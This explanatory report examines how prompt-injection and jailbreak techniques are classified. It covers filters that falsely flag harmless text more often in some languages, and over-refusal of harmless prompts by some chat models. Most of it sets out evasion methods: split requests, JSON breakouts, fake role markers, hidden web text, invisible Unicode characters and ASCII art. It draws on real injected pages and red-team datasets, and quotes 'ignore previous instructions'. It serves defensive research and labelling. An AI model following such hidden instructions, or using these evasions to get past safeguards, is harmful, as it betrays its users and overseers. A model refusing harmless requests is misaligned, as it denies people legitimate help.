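Some filters wrongly flag harmless text far more often in certain languages than in others. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guardrail whose larger version had a false-positive rate of 16.1% in English, 52.6% in Southeast Asian languages and 60.7% in Indic languages, which include Hindi and Bengali. Those two groups also lost more harmful examples than any other when developers prepared the data, because the model used for translation refused to translate them.

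In BELLS-O, Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model used as a filter, wrongly flagged 1.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and 20.2% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, wrongly flagged about 20% of both. The two filters had similar rates for low-resource languages, but only Ministral 3B put speakers of those languages at a disadvantage, so a fair test has to include the rate in English.

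Chat models can show the same bias. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models refused harmless prompts more often in Indic languages than in English in all 20 pairings of model and language. In English, they refused less than 3%. TukaBench found no such pattern for refusals in African languages, but Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected 12% of harmless prompts in English and 46% in Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba.

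A model can also refuse neutral prompts in English but accept them in another language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on neutral sentence templates about different groups of people. The model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili, apparently because particular English words triggered the refusals.

A filter may have a low false-positive rate because it detects little harmful text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested hate-speech filters on implicit hate and on harmless text designed to resemble it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged between 20% and 31% of the harmless text, with no clear difference between languages. But it missed 77% of implicit hate in Hindi written in Latin letters, compared with 9% to 24% in nine other languages. In Arabic, another filter, PolyGuard, wrongly flagged 69.0% of harmless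 text and missed 15.9% of implicit hate. Operators therefore need both error rates for each language, since lowering one can raise the other.

The label "translated" is also hard to apply to live traffic. A red team knows that it translated a prompt, but an analyst who finds a message in Kiswahili usually can't tell whether the sender translated it or speaks Kiswahili. The analyst can record the language and script, but needs evidence from the request itself before calling the message an attack.

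## Structural evasions and rendering evasions

An attacker can get a request written in plain English past a filter or a reviewer by changing how the words are arranged or how they appear on a screen. A structural evasion changes the arrangement of the content or how software parses it, for example by splitting a word in two. A rendering evasion relies on a difference between what the screen shows and what the model or filter receives, as when a web page contains white text on a white background.

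### A test to separate them

A structural evasion would still work if people, filters and models all saw exactly the same characters, while a rendering evasion would not.

Suppose the chatbot in the marmalade exercise has an input filter that blocks the word "marmalade". A tester asks the chatbot to join "marma" and "lade". This evasion is structural, because the filter misses the word even though everyone sees the same characters. Another tester hides an instruction in white letters on a white web page, where the chatbot can read it but a visitor can't. This evasion depends on rendering, because the visitor could read the same characters in black.

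A labeller should try two ways of making the versions match, showing the visitor the raw text and giving the filter the displayed text. If either change defeats the evasion, the evasion depends on rendering. Showing the visitor the raw text exposes the white letters. Giving the filter the displayed text works when, for example, a page's source code has an empty comment, which browsers don't display, in the middle of "marmalade". Visitors see the whole word, but a filter that reads the source finds two fragments. Showing visitors the source wouldn't help the filter detect the word.

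The test separates rendering evasions from all other techniques, not just from structural evasions. Base64 and translation also work when everyone sees the same characters, but they keep their own labels because they rewrite the text instead of rearranging it. Look-alike letters could reasonably be labeled both obfuscation and rendering evasion. With a Cyrillic "а" in "banana", the screen shows a familiar word while the filter receives a different code point.

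Few taxonomies explicitly separate structural from rendering evasions, and most mix the two with each other or with encoding. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, entry AML.T0068 in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both "small text, text colored the same as the background, or hidden HTML elements" and inputs "obscured via an encoding scheme such as base64 or rot13". All of these techniques are meant to avoid detection by people or guardrails, but an analyst who has only the label can't tell whether to decode the text or inspect the page.

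*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published match to the test. It classifies indirect prompt injections on nine yes-or-no dimensions, including whether the attack needs several inputs, whether the user can see the instruction, and whether a reviewer could understand it once exposed. An instruction in a page comment is therefore hidden but understandable, while a Base64 string in the body of the page is visible but needs decoding. Chang and colleagues assign visibility only relative to a stated view, because a developer reading the source can see a comment that visitors can't. They have no dimension for data formats or fake role markers, so their taxonomy covers only some structural evasions.

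### Splitting a request

Splitting works when a filter checks smaller pieces of text than the model receives. The pieces can be parts of a word, elements of a web page, messages in a conversation or entire documents. Unit 42 describes web pages that spread one sentence over several HTML elements. A simple scanner checks each element separately and flags nothing, but the model receives the text of the whole section, including the complete sentence.

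Chang and colleagues describe an attack that split its instructions to the coding agent Devin across two pages. The first page contained instructions to start a local web server for Devin's files and then visit the second page. The second contained instructions to open the server to the internet and send out its address. Starting a local server is routine for a programmer, so a filter that checked only the first page might well have allowed it. If one page had contained all these steps, the attack would not have counted as split, because the classification depends on how many inputs the attacker supplies, not how many steps the agent takes.

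*Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, 2025) describes payload splitting as giving the model harmless-looking parts and asking it to reassemble and carry them out. Hong and colleagues note that attacks of this kind depend on the target reconstructing the hidden task. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the model lost track of the parts.

In a "mosaic" attack, which Chang and colleagues mention for contrast, a user asks several innocent questions in separate conversations and combines the answers outside the system, so the model never receives the assembled content. For example, if a chatbot won't give recipes, someone who wants a cake recipe could ask about flour in one chat, eggs in the next and oven temperatures in a third. A filter that checks each chat separately could not find a recipe in any of them.

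Splitting also has a lower limit. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for generating and testing jailbreaks, defines "Input Fragmentation" so broadly that it includes fragments of single words. By that definition "b.a.n.a.n.a" is a split request, although Giarrusso and colleagues put it in their obfuscation family. A workable rule is to class a request as obfuscated if deleting the separators restores the text, and as split if the reader has to follow an instruction about which pieces to join and in what order.

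### Data formats, code and false markers

Programs use JSON to exchange data as labelled fields. The request to sing Grandma a song could become a record with "action" set to "sing" and "listener" set to "Grandma". XML, computer code and web markup can carry the same request. Every reader sees the same characters, but a filter trained on ordinary sentences may not detect the request.

Hong and colleagues treat this as a model weakness called format exploitation. In one form, the attacker asks for the answer as a table, a code block or a set of tags, because safety training carries over poorly to unusual formats. In the other, the attacker presents the request as a summary or translation task. Their taxonomy of attack techniques lists rewriting a request as code or markup under "Obfuscation and Encoding", so anyone who counts only the technique labels will count requests written in JSON in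 the same category as requests encoded in Base64.

Wu and colleagues have nine types of attack, and four of them overlap with structural evasion:

- Input Fragmentation splits a request across pieces, turns, encodings or tokens.
- Formal Language Exploitation turns it into code, pseudo-code or structured data.
- Code Injection puts instructions into code blocks, function arguments or simulated tool outputs.
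- Obfuscation & Encryption uses ciphers, unusual encodings or "unusual formatting".

The other five are persuasion, nested scenarios, bad examples for the model to copy, prefix injection and a hybrid type for attacks that combine several tactics. Separating formal languages from ciphers is an improvement on a single obfuscation label, because reading JSON and decoding Base64 require different software. The types still overlap. A Python program that joins "marma" and "lade" is both fragmented and written in a formal language, and could also count as a hybrid. Yet Wu and colleagues had a language model choose exactly one type for each of the roughly 100,000 prompts they used to train their attack generator. They have no type for rendering, which makes some sense for a framework that sends text straight to a model without displaying it to a person. Still, white text would probably be classified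 as "unusual formatting".

Data formats also let an attacker break out of the place meant for data. In JSON, a closing bracket ends a record. Unit 42 found a page whose text contained closing brackets followed by a new field that marked the page's advert as approved. If a reviewing system pasted that text into its own JSON record, the model might treat the false field as part of the real record. Database programmers have long had a reliable defence against a similar trick: they send commands and data separately. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out that this defence isn't available for language models, because they receive instructions and data through one channel.

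False role markers exploit the same weakness. An application joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and any tool results into one text before sending it to the model, with markers showing where each part begins. An attacker can type something that resembles a marker, followed by text that appears to come from the operator. Hill and colleagues call one version "markup language abuse", in which an attacker uses Markdown or HTML to confuse the model about which text comes from the system and which from the user. An application can convert typed markers into ordinary characters so that only it can produce real ones, but the model may still treat text that resembles a marker as genuine.

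An attacker can similarly imitate a policy file, for example with a list of settings in which "singing" is "allowed". It is hard to tell whether the layout or the claim of authority makes such an attack work. Sending the same claim as an ordinary sentence would help separate the two. If "the operator allows singing" works just as well, the attack relies on claimed authority, and its structure contributes little.

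### Text that a web page hides

A web page's source contains text and instructions for displaying it. Browsers follow these instructions, but software that prepares a page for a language model often discards them and keeps only the text. The model can then receive text that a browser would hide, with nothing to distinguish it from the visible text.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of such text. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices, and confirmed about 15,400 injected prompts after a partly manual review. About 70% were in places browsers never display. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before a page, and 356 were in HTML comments.

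Another 4,608 prompts were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in a browser some months later, about a third of these prompts were gone. Of those they could still check, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The most common hiding methods were low contrast between text and background (2,397 cases), other elements covering the text (1,860), placement outside the visible part of the page (1,802) and tiny text (1,358). Many prompts were hidden in more than one way. The count of hidden prompts may be somewhat high, because it includes any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. People can often read text slightly below that ratio.

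Hidden text isn't necessarily malicious. More than 4,000 of the prompts were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work from automated collection, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Websites also hide text for good reasons, such as to provide labels that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the prompts worked by asking 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in four versions. Models followed the injected prompt 3.9% of the time when given plain text, 1.1% with the HTML source, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the complete server response. The researchers explain the difference by saying that markup gives the model clues that someone has hidden the text. The results for the HTML source and the complete response are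 weak evidence for this, because many of those inputs were too long for the model, and a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the complete-response runs ended in errors. The snapshot is a better comparison because only 3.5% of its runs ended in errors, but it may have left out some hidden prompts. Plain text also omits any prompts placed in HTTP headers, so 3.9% may understate how often models follow the prompts they receive.

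### Invisible and reversed characters

Some Unicode characters are invisible. One group, the tag characters, contains a counterpart for every ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. The letter "h" is code point 104, and its tag counterpart is code point 917,608. A sentence written in tag characters takes up no space on the screen. Cisco credits the security researcher Riley Goodside with showing, in January 2024, that ChatGPT could read and follow such a sentence. Cisco attributes this to the tokenizer, which split each invisible character in a way that let the model recover the letter.

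Zero-width characters are invisible too, and attackers use them in two ways. An attacker can put one between the letters of a visible word, as Unit 42 found with "Sale", so that a person still sees the word but an exact-match filter misses it. An attacker can also write a hidden message using one zero-width character as 0 and another as 1, with eight characters for each letter. This second method is also a character encoding, because someone who exposed the characters would still have to decode them.

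Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested both kinds of hidden message on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. Each test was a trivia question with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without a hint about hidden text or a tool for running code, each model complied at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, compliance ranged from 0 to 11%. With both, compliance rose steeply. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters.

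The high figures mainly show what the models could decode when told to look. Graves acknowledges that an attacker who controls only a web page usually can't give that hint. But the low figures may understate the risk in other settings. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which someone added tag characters to a "skill", a file of instructions that a user installs for Claude. The visible text was ordinary security advice, and the invisible text contained an instruction to run a command. Claude had reason to follow instructions in that file because the user had installed it for that purpose.

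Removing invisible characters is easy, but some have legitimate uses. The emoji for the flag of England consists of a black flag followed by six tag characters. Cisco suggests a rule that detects text with more than ten tag characters, which would allow one English flag but probably not two. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage text in some Indian scripts and break up emoji made of several joined symbols.

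Reversed text is a rendering evasion that uses an invisible character to change the order in which the visible ones appear. Unicode has controls for text direction because people mix Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left, with English. After one of these controls, the right-to-left override, the stored word "stressed" appears on the screen as "desserts", but the model still receives "stressed". Graves writes that Boucher and Anderson had earlier used direction controls to hide flaws in computer code from programmers reviewing it. Typing "desserts" backwards without the control character is not a rendering evasion, because the person and the model both get "stressed".

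Fonts can produce a similar mismatch without any invisible characters. A font assigns a shape to each code point, so an attacker can supply one that displays "tea" when the file contains "ink". *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark for hidden prompts in PDF files, describes malicious fonts that make the displayed shapes differ from the extracted characters. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) separates this failure from hidden text. Every character is drawn visibly, so a scanner that looks for tiny or transparent letters won't detect the mismatch.

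### Hiding from a person or from a filter

White text hides an instruction from a person but not from a filter that reads the source. An invisible character inside "Sale" hides the word from the filter, though a person still sees "Sale". A label such as "hidden text" should therefore come with a note of whether the text is hidden from people, filters or both.

Breitinger and colleagues build their taxonomy around this problem. They study digital forensics, where an examiner may use an AI assistant to search a suspect's computer, and the suspect may have planted text for the assistant to find. They call it a perception gap when a tool, a person and a model perceive the same evidence differently. The table shows some of their examples for a text-extraction tool, an examiner viewing documents normally, and a text-only model.

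| Where the text is | Extraction tool | Examiner | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a document | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it |
| White letters on white in a PDF | Sees it | Misses it | Sees it |
| Data fields attached to a photograph | Sees it | Misses it | Sees it if the tool passes it on |
| Words inside a picture | Can't read it | Sees it | Can't read it |

The entries in the table depend on which tools the examiner and the model use. An examiner who reads the extracted text instead of the PDF will see the white letters, and optical character recognition (OCR) will let the model read the text in the last row.

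An attacker can also exploit a perception gap without hiding anything. Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk, along with an openly readable note identifying the animals as triceratopses. When asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, Gemma 4 12B answered no and cited the note. The model could process images, but the forensic software passed it every file as text, so it couldn't check the photographs, which the examiner could have done at a glance. This demonstration was a single run, and because the answer cited the note, an attentive examiner had a reason to look at the photographs.

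### Unit 42's study of real web pages

Unit 42 classifies prompts from real web pages along two axes: the attacker's intent and "payload engineering", which is how the prompt is built and placed. Payload engineering includes delivery methods, which are ways to embed the prompt in the page, and jailbreak methods, which are ways to word or disguise it. Unit 42 counted 22 delivery and jailbreak techniques in total.

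The division between delivery and jailbreak methods doesn't match the division between rendering and structural evasions. Transparent text and text outside the visible page are delivery methods. Invisible characters and reversed text are jailbreak methods, grouped with Base64 and splitting a sentence across page elements. An analyst counting every prompt that people couldn't see would have to include techniques from both the delivery and jailbreak categories.

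Severity depends only on intent, because defenders seldom know which techniques succeeded.

| Severity | What the attacker wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | To disrupt or annoy, without lasting harm | Irrelevant output; keeping bots away from a site |
| Medium | To bias the model's judgment | Favourable reviews; approval of a job applicant |
| High | Money, or the spread of scams | Unauthorised payments; approval of a fraudulent advert |
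| Critical | Damage to systems or large leaks of data | Deleting a database; revealing a system prompt |

These ratings measure how severe an attack would be if it worked. A web page comment with instructions for AIs to delete their databases is rated critical, even if no AI that reads the page has a database to delete. Hidden text on another site, with instructions to write the word "cabbage" five million times, is rated at the low end of the scale.

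The most elaborate page that Unit 42 describes is a scam advert for "military glasses", which it first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert, some of which the scammers had labelled in the code as numbered layers. Some attempts used white, transparent or zero-sized text. Others used look-alike letters, several languages, Base64 or the false JSON field. One hidden message was disguised as new system instructions and said that a compliance team had already checked the advert. A script assembled another message only after the page had loaded, when a quick scan would already have finished. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an advert reviewer in actual use.

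Most pages in the study were much simpler, and 75.8% contained only one injected prompt. The most common intents were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Visible text was the most common delivery method (37.8%), followed by text inside HTML attributes, which are settings within a page's tags (19.8%), and styling that stops the browser from displaying an element (16.9%). Social engineering, such as false claims of authority, made up 85.2% of jailbreak methods. Breaking out of JSON or similar syntax made up 7.0%, and repeating the command in several languages made up 2.1%.

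Khodayari and colleagues found far fewer visible prompts, with 87% of their collection hidden. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team collected. Half of the prompts Khodayari's team collected were in HTTP headers, a delivery method Unit 42 doesn't list. Neither study can show how common the subtler evasions are. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases in plain wording, so they would usually have missed prompts that were split up, encoded or written in invisible characters.

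### Hard cases

ASCII art makes pictures out of typed characters. Here is the word "HI":

```
#  #  ###
#  #   #
####   #
#  #   #
#  #  ###
```

ASCII art can show a person two large letters, while a text filter receives only rows of hash marks and spaces and finds no word. It is structural by the test, because the screen displays exactly the characters that the filter received.

"Structural" is the better label for ASCII art if the aim is to record whether the display and the raw text differ. There is also a reasonable argument for "rendering", because the word exists only in the layout and a font with letters of unequal width can ruin it. The remedy is similar to the one for a rendering evasion too, since a filter that looked at a screenshot might read the word easily. Adding a note that the meaning depends on layout would point defenders to that remedy. *Evading Toxicity Detection with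 ASCII-art* (2024) uses neither label and calls these attacks "spatial". It includes a font whose large letters are made of smaller text, so a filter reading line by line finds different words from the ones a person sees from a distance.

The drawing may also matter less than it appears to. *ArtPrompt* (2024), the paper that introduced the ASCII-art jailbreak, replaces only the words likely to cause a refusal. Models often failed to recognise the drawn word but could guess it from the rest of the prompt. In a request to spread orange ▢ on toast, for instance, a model could guess "marmalade" almost as easily from the blank square as from a drawing of the word. A tester can check this by replacing the art with a blank. If the attack works equally well, it depends on leaving the word out, and the art is unnecessary.

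Vertical text can go either way, depending on how someone made it. A single word with one letter per line is structural in the weakest sense, since a filter can restore it by deleting the line breaks. Two words side by side are harder:

```
c d
a o
t g
```

If "cat" and "dog" are written downwards in side-by-side columns, removing the spaces and line breaks produces "cdaotg", so a filter has to read down the columns to find the words. Turning "cat" on its side with a web styling instruction isn't an evasion, because the stored word stays intact. A PDF file can place each letter at its own position on the page, so it can store the letters in a scrambled order and still display "cat". This evasion depends on rendering because the letters form the word only when the page is displayed.

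An HTML comment that contains an instruction is a rendering evasion if the model receives the page's source and the person sees only the displayed page. If the software removes comments before the model reads the page, there is no evasion because neither the model nor the person sees the instruction. If a programmer asks an AI assistant to review the source, both see the comment. The classification therefore depends on which version of the page the model and the person each saw, and a record needs to include this.

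Text in images is the clearest case of a rendering evasion that hides text from software rather than from people. A photograph of a sign saying "Sing to Grandma" contains no letters for a text filter to search, but a model that can read pictures still receives the words. Faint lettering can do the opposite, hiding words from a person while the model reads them. If the lettering is clear and the filter can read pictures as well as the model can, both the filter and people can read the words, so the image is not a rendering evasion.

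An attacker who puts text into a picture to avoid a text filter may also weaken the attack. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) cites earlier work in which converting untrusted text to images reduced how often models carried out injected commands, on two benchmarks and even when attackers adapted. In one of the paper's examples, a model obeyed a command planted in a text document but ignored it in a picture of the same page, while still answering the user's question. The protection depends on what the attacker tells the model to do and how they deliver the command.

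### Assembling and comparing

To catch a structural evasion, a filter has to check the assembled content, which means joining fragments, reading the values out of any JSON and taking earlier messages into account. Chang and colleagues warn that defences which inspect each input separately can miss an attack whose parts are harmless alone. Checking the model's answer is often simpler, but Hong and colleagues note that an output check can't undo a tool action an agent has already taken.

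A defender has to compare the displayed version with the raw one to detect a rendering evasion. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes PhantomLint, a detector that looks for content in PDF and HTML files that a model would receive but a person wouldn't see. A difference only justifies a closer look, because screen-reader labels and programmers' comments also produce one. A person or classifier still has to check whether the extra text is addressed to an AI.

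A system could avoid the comparison by giving the model only a picture of the displayed page. White letters, comments and tag characters would disappear, along with some text that blind visitors rely on. The picture would still show "marma" and "lade", which a filter would have to join.

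## Whether people and models can apply the labels consistently

Two testers can read the same definitions and still disagree about whether ASCII art is a structural evasion. If such disagreements are common, a red team's statistics depend partly on who did the labelling.

A usable taxonomy needs clear boundaries between categories and a category for every attack. Labellers should agree with each other, and labels should mean the same thing over time. These requirements can conflict. A category called "other" covers every attack that fits nowhere else, but an analyst learns almost nothing from it. Adding a category for every new attack improves coverage but makes this year's counts hard to compare with last year's.

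### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way, but this share can be high by chance. Suppose Ana and Ben each read the same 100 prompts and decide which ones use role play.

| | Ben: role play | Ben: no role play |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: role play | 15 | 5 |
| Ana: no role play | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 prompts. But each of them answers "role play" for 20% of the prompts. If they had answered at random at that rate, they would both have chosen "role play" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of prompts and both rejected it for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

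κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values above about 0.6 "substantial", but that cutoff is only a convention.

The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose Ana and Ben now look for ASCII art, and each finds five examples, with no overlap. They still agree on 90% of the prompts, all of which they both rejected. Chance agreement is now 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05.

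### The Sapienza study

Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students from Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva-7B, an Italian model with seven billion parameters that is far weaker than current leading models. The students produced one of the few public sets of jailbreak conversations with technique labels. They worked in groups on nine tasks. Three concerned data (eliciting gender bias, ethnic bias and privacy violations), three concerned the model (physical harm, other harm and false statements), and three concerned the application (breaking an arbitrary rule, revealing a hidden word and extracting the system prompt).

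Giarrusso and colleagues labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand, giving each one every technique that applied. Their taxonomy has 50 techniques in seven families, plus two labels outside the families for automatic attacks and direct requests. Of the conversations, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

| Label | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants false premises or bad examples, or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
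| Impersonation and fiction | Sets up a role, a story or an innocent context | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to logic, authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or breaks up the request | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model competing goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or a mode without rules | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
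| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Automatic attacks | Reuses a trigger found by a search program | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The seven families' successes add up to 311, compared with 185 successful conversations, because one success can count for several families. The rates therefore don't show what each family achieved by itself. If a student combined role play with Base64 and succeeded only because of the role play, the success would still count for encoding.

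Encoding and obfuscation had a success rate only three percentage points above that of direct requests. With four fewer successes, the two rates would have been almost equal, so the gap could easily be luck. The mix of tasks also affects the rates. Giarrusso and colleagues report that attempts to break the arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, so any family that students used often for that task would look more effective than it was.

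The 9.4% may mostly reflect short trigger phrases rather than encoding. The family includes these phrases as "lexical techniques", although they encode nothing, and students who used them without any other technique succeeded 12 times. If those 12 are among the family's 13 successes, then Base64, look-alike letters, split words and the family's other techniques together produced at most one success. It is unclear whether they are, because Giarrusso and colleagues put attacks that relied mainly on automatically discovered triggers under "automatic attacks", which also has 12 successes.

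Success rates vary just as much within the goal-conflict family. The overall rate was 11.9%, but conversations that used prefix injection succeeded 31.1% of the time. When students paired prefix injection with "objective juxtaposition", which combines a legitimate goal with a forbidden one, they succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations.

Even the label "prefix injection" is unclear. Wei and colleagues used it in 2023 for asking the model to begin its answer with a particular phrase. Giarrusso and colleagues define it as adding text that the model treats as part of the earlier conversation, and count the requested opening as a common variant. Someone who knew only the first definition would miss some of the attacks that Giarrusso and colleagues labelled as prefix injection.

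Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many people labelled each conversation or how often they agreed. The project's website gives different success rates from the paper, based on 1,398 conversations, of which 195 succeeded, although it also gives the paper's totals. Persuasion's success rate is 17.1% on the website, compared with 14.4% in the paper, which moves it from third to first among the seven families. Encoding and obfuscation falls to 7.8% and stays last. The site doesn't explain the differences, but they show that small changes to the data can reorder the top three families.

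### Noticing an attack and naming it

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could detect these attacks, and whether including the taxonomy in its prompt helped. They used 91 conversations, all successful attacks, and excluded the three application tasks because they considered malicious intent too subjective to judge there. GPT-5 received the student's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign".

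| | Detected without the taxonomy | Missed without the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected with the taxonomy | 58 | 13 |
| Missed with the taxonomy | 2 | 18 |

GPT-5 detected 60 of the 91 jailbreak conversations (65.9%) without the list of attack techniques in its prompt and 71 (78.0%) with it. It caught 13 that it had previously missed and missed 2 that it had previously caught, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. But the test included no harmless conversations, so the false-positive rate is unknown, and a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The long list may have made GPT-5 more suspicious of every conversation. Ruling this out would have required running the same two prompts on harmless conversations.

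In a separate test, GPT-5 read each conversation up to the model's final reply and had to identify the techniques likely to make the model comply. Giving GPT-5 the taxonomy raised its average recall, the share of human labels it found, only from 0.22 to 0.26 for families and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the techniques within them. Labeling all 185 successful conversations "impersonation" would have found 105 of the 311 family labels, or about a third. This comparison is rough because GPT-5 saw only some of those conversations and the researchers may have averaged recall differently.

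Detecting an attack is easier than naming its technique because any one clue is enough. Suppose a tester asks the marmalade chatbot to play a forgetful librarian, says the secret word is needed urgently for research, and asks for an answer that begins "Of course". A detector can correctly report an attack if it detects only the role play, or if it identifies no technique but detects the request for the forbidden word. To get full recall on techniques, it has to find the role play, the urgency, the research excuse and the requested opening, and give each one the label that the human chose.

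GPT-5 also had a harder task in the naming test than the human labellers. They recorded which techniques a conversation contained, while GPT-5 had to pick out the ones likely to work. If a student tried flattery and then role play, GPT-5 might reasonably have left out the flattery, which would have lowered its recall. Nobody knows how well two people would have agreed on these labels, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors may reflect inconsistent human labelling.

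### What other studies found

A newer study suggests that models can identify techniques well when the rules are explicit. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections only by how the attacker builds the text, not by the attacker's goal or the point of entry. Its six classes are instruction manipulation, structural spoofing, obfuscation, social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion. These divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack texts from public datasets, quoting the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing Claude's labels.

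Six classes and 300 texts gave 1,800 yes-or-no decisions to compare, and kappa was 0.95. Claude Opus 5.5 found at least 92% of the human labels in every class, far above GPT-5's recall in the Italian test. Claude is newer than GPT-5, and it read single attack texts rather than whole conversations. It also had a test for each class that a labeller can apply to the text alone, without guessing what the attacker wanted.

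Several rules settle likely disputes. Telling the model to be a librarian is scenario framing, but a user's claim to be a librarian is social engineering. "The operator allows singing" is social engineering when written as an ordinary sentence, but structural spoofing when placed behind a false role marker. Labellers decode any disguised text before applying the other tests, because a Base64 string might contain a role or a false claim. Damianakis and Psounis checked four boundaries where they expected confusion and found that Claude and the human had chosen opposite sides on only two of 300 texts.

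Claude and the human chose exactly the same classes for 87.3% of texts, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure that can give partial credit when two sets of labels overlap, was 0.89 for classes and 0.70 for techniques. Claude's own labels also varied between runs. When it labelled 64 texts twice, one at a time, it chose identical techniques for 83% of them. When it received four or eight texts at once, the match with the one-at-a-time runs fell to 73%.

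The human labeller in this comparison had helped write the rules, so the results show that Claude can apply the taxonomy much as its creator does. The comparison would need a second human labeller to show whether two outsiders would agree with each other.

The study also shows why a single kappa value can be misleading. Instruction manipulation applied to nearly every text, and Claude and the human disagreed about it in only one of 300 cases, which gave a kappa of 0.92. Two more disagreements would have lowered kappa to between 0.7 and 0.8, although raw agreement would still have been 99%.

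Small labelling errors can also distort the totals, especially if most of them go in the same direction. Claude labelled 110 of the 300 texts as obfuscation, and the human agreed with about 98 of those but added only two others. When Damianakis and Psounis corrected for such errors in 4,000 attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest, the share with obfuscation fell from 68.7% to 63.2% and the share with social engineering from 66.6% to 59.3%. An analyst who compared two datasets labelled by different models could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between attackers.

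Judging whether an attack worked seems easier than labelling its technique. In *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, three people judged 100 model responses against a written standard for success. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two labellers, was 0.86. That is higher than the alpha of 0.70 for techniques, though the measures and texts differ.

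*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports how well six language models agreed when they sorted prompts, mostly by the attacker's goal. Kappa was at least 0.60 for narrow categories such as keylogging and password cracking, but only 0.37 for malware. Keyloggers are a kind of malware, so the models had to choose between two correct labels for keylogging prompts. Two experts also checked 300 prompts, half of which the models had disagreed on. Such a check is useful because all six models can make the same mistake.

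### Lists that grow and shrink

Old and new records aren't comparable if the categories changed in between, even if people agree perfectly on the labels today. The Arcanum taxonomy grew from 107 to 172 entries in the update that Executive Offense announced, with 41 new techniques, 12 new evasions and 9 new intents. CrowdStrike's count grew from more than 150 techniques, as reported in its *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, to more than 185 by March 2026 and more than 220 in the current version of its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*.

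Some of this growth reflects new kinds of attack, particularly on AI agents that use tools, but a longer list doesn't necessarily mean more kinds of attack. CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions in July, including "cognitive token suppression", in which the attacker forbids words that models use to apologise or explain a safety policy. Wei and colleagues had described almost the same technique in 2023 as "refusal suppression".

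HiddenLayer added entries too, including "refusal hijacking", in which the attacker dictates a form of refusal that itself contains the forbidden content. But Lu also removed or merged several techniques in the update that rebuilt the company's list of objectives. The changes affect old records in different ways:

- "Templating" became "response priming". A team can update its old labels automatically.
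- "Unspeakable tokens" became a subtype of "glitch tokens", and "repeating output" became part of "stop-token prevention". A team can update these automatically as well, and keep the old label as a detail.
- "Zero-shot prompting" disappeared because it was too broad and overlapped with ordinary prompting. Any attack that had only this label now has none.
- ASCII art is no longer a separate technique, and Lu names no replacement. Somebody has to reread each old prompt to decide where it belongs.

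New entries can cause the same problem as removals. Arcanum's update added an entry for "adversarial poetry". If a red team had filed 30 poems under the nearest label before the update and 30 more under the new one afterwards, its records would show poetry attacks rising from zero to 30, even though attackers hadn't changed their behavior. Arcanum's permanent codes can't prevent this, because the old code still exists but now covers fewer attacks. The team would need to record the taxonomy's version with each label and relabel at least a sample of its old prompts.

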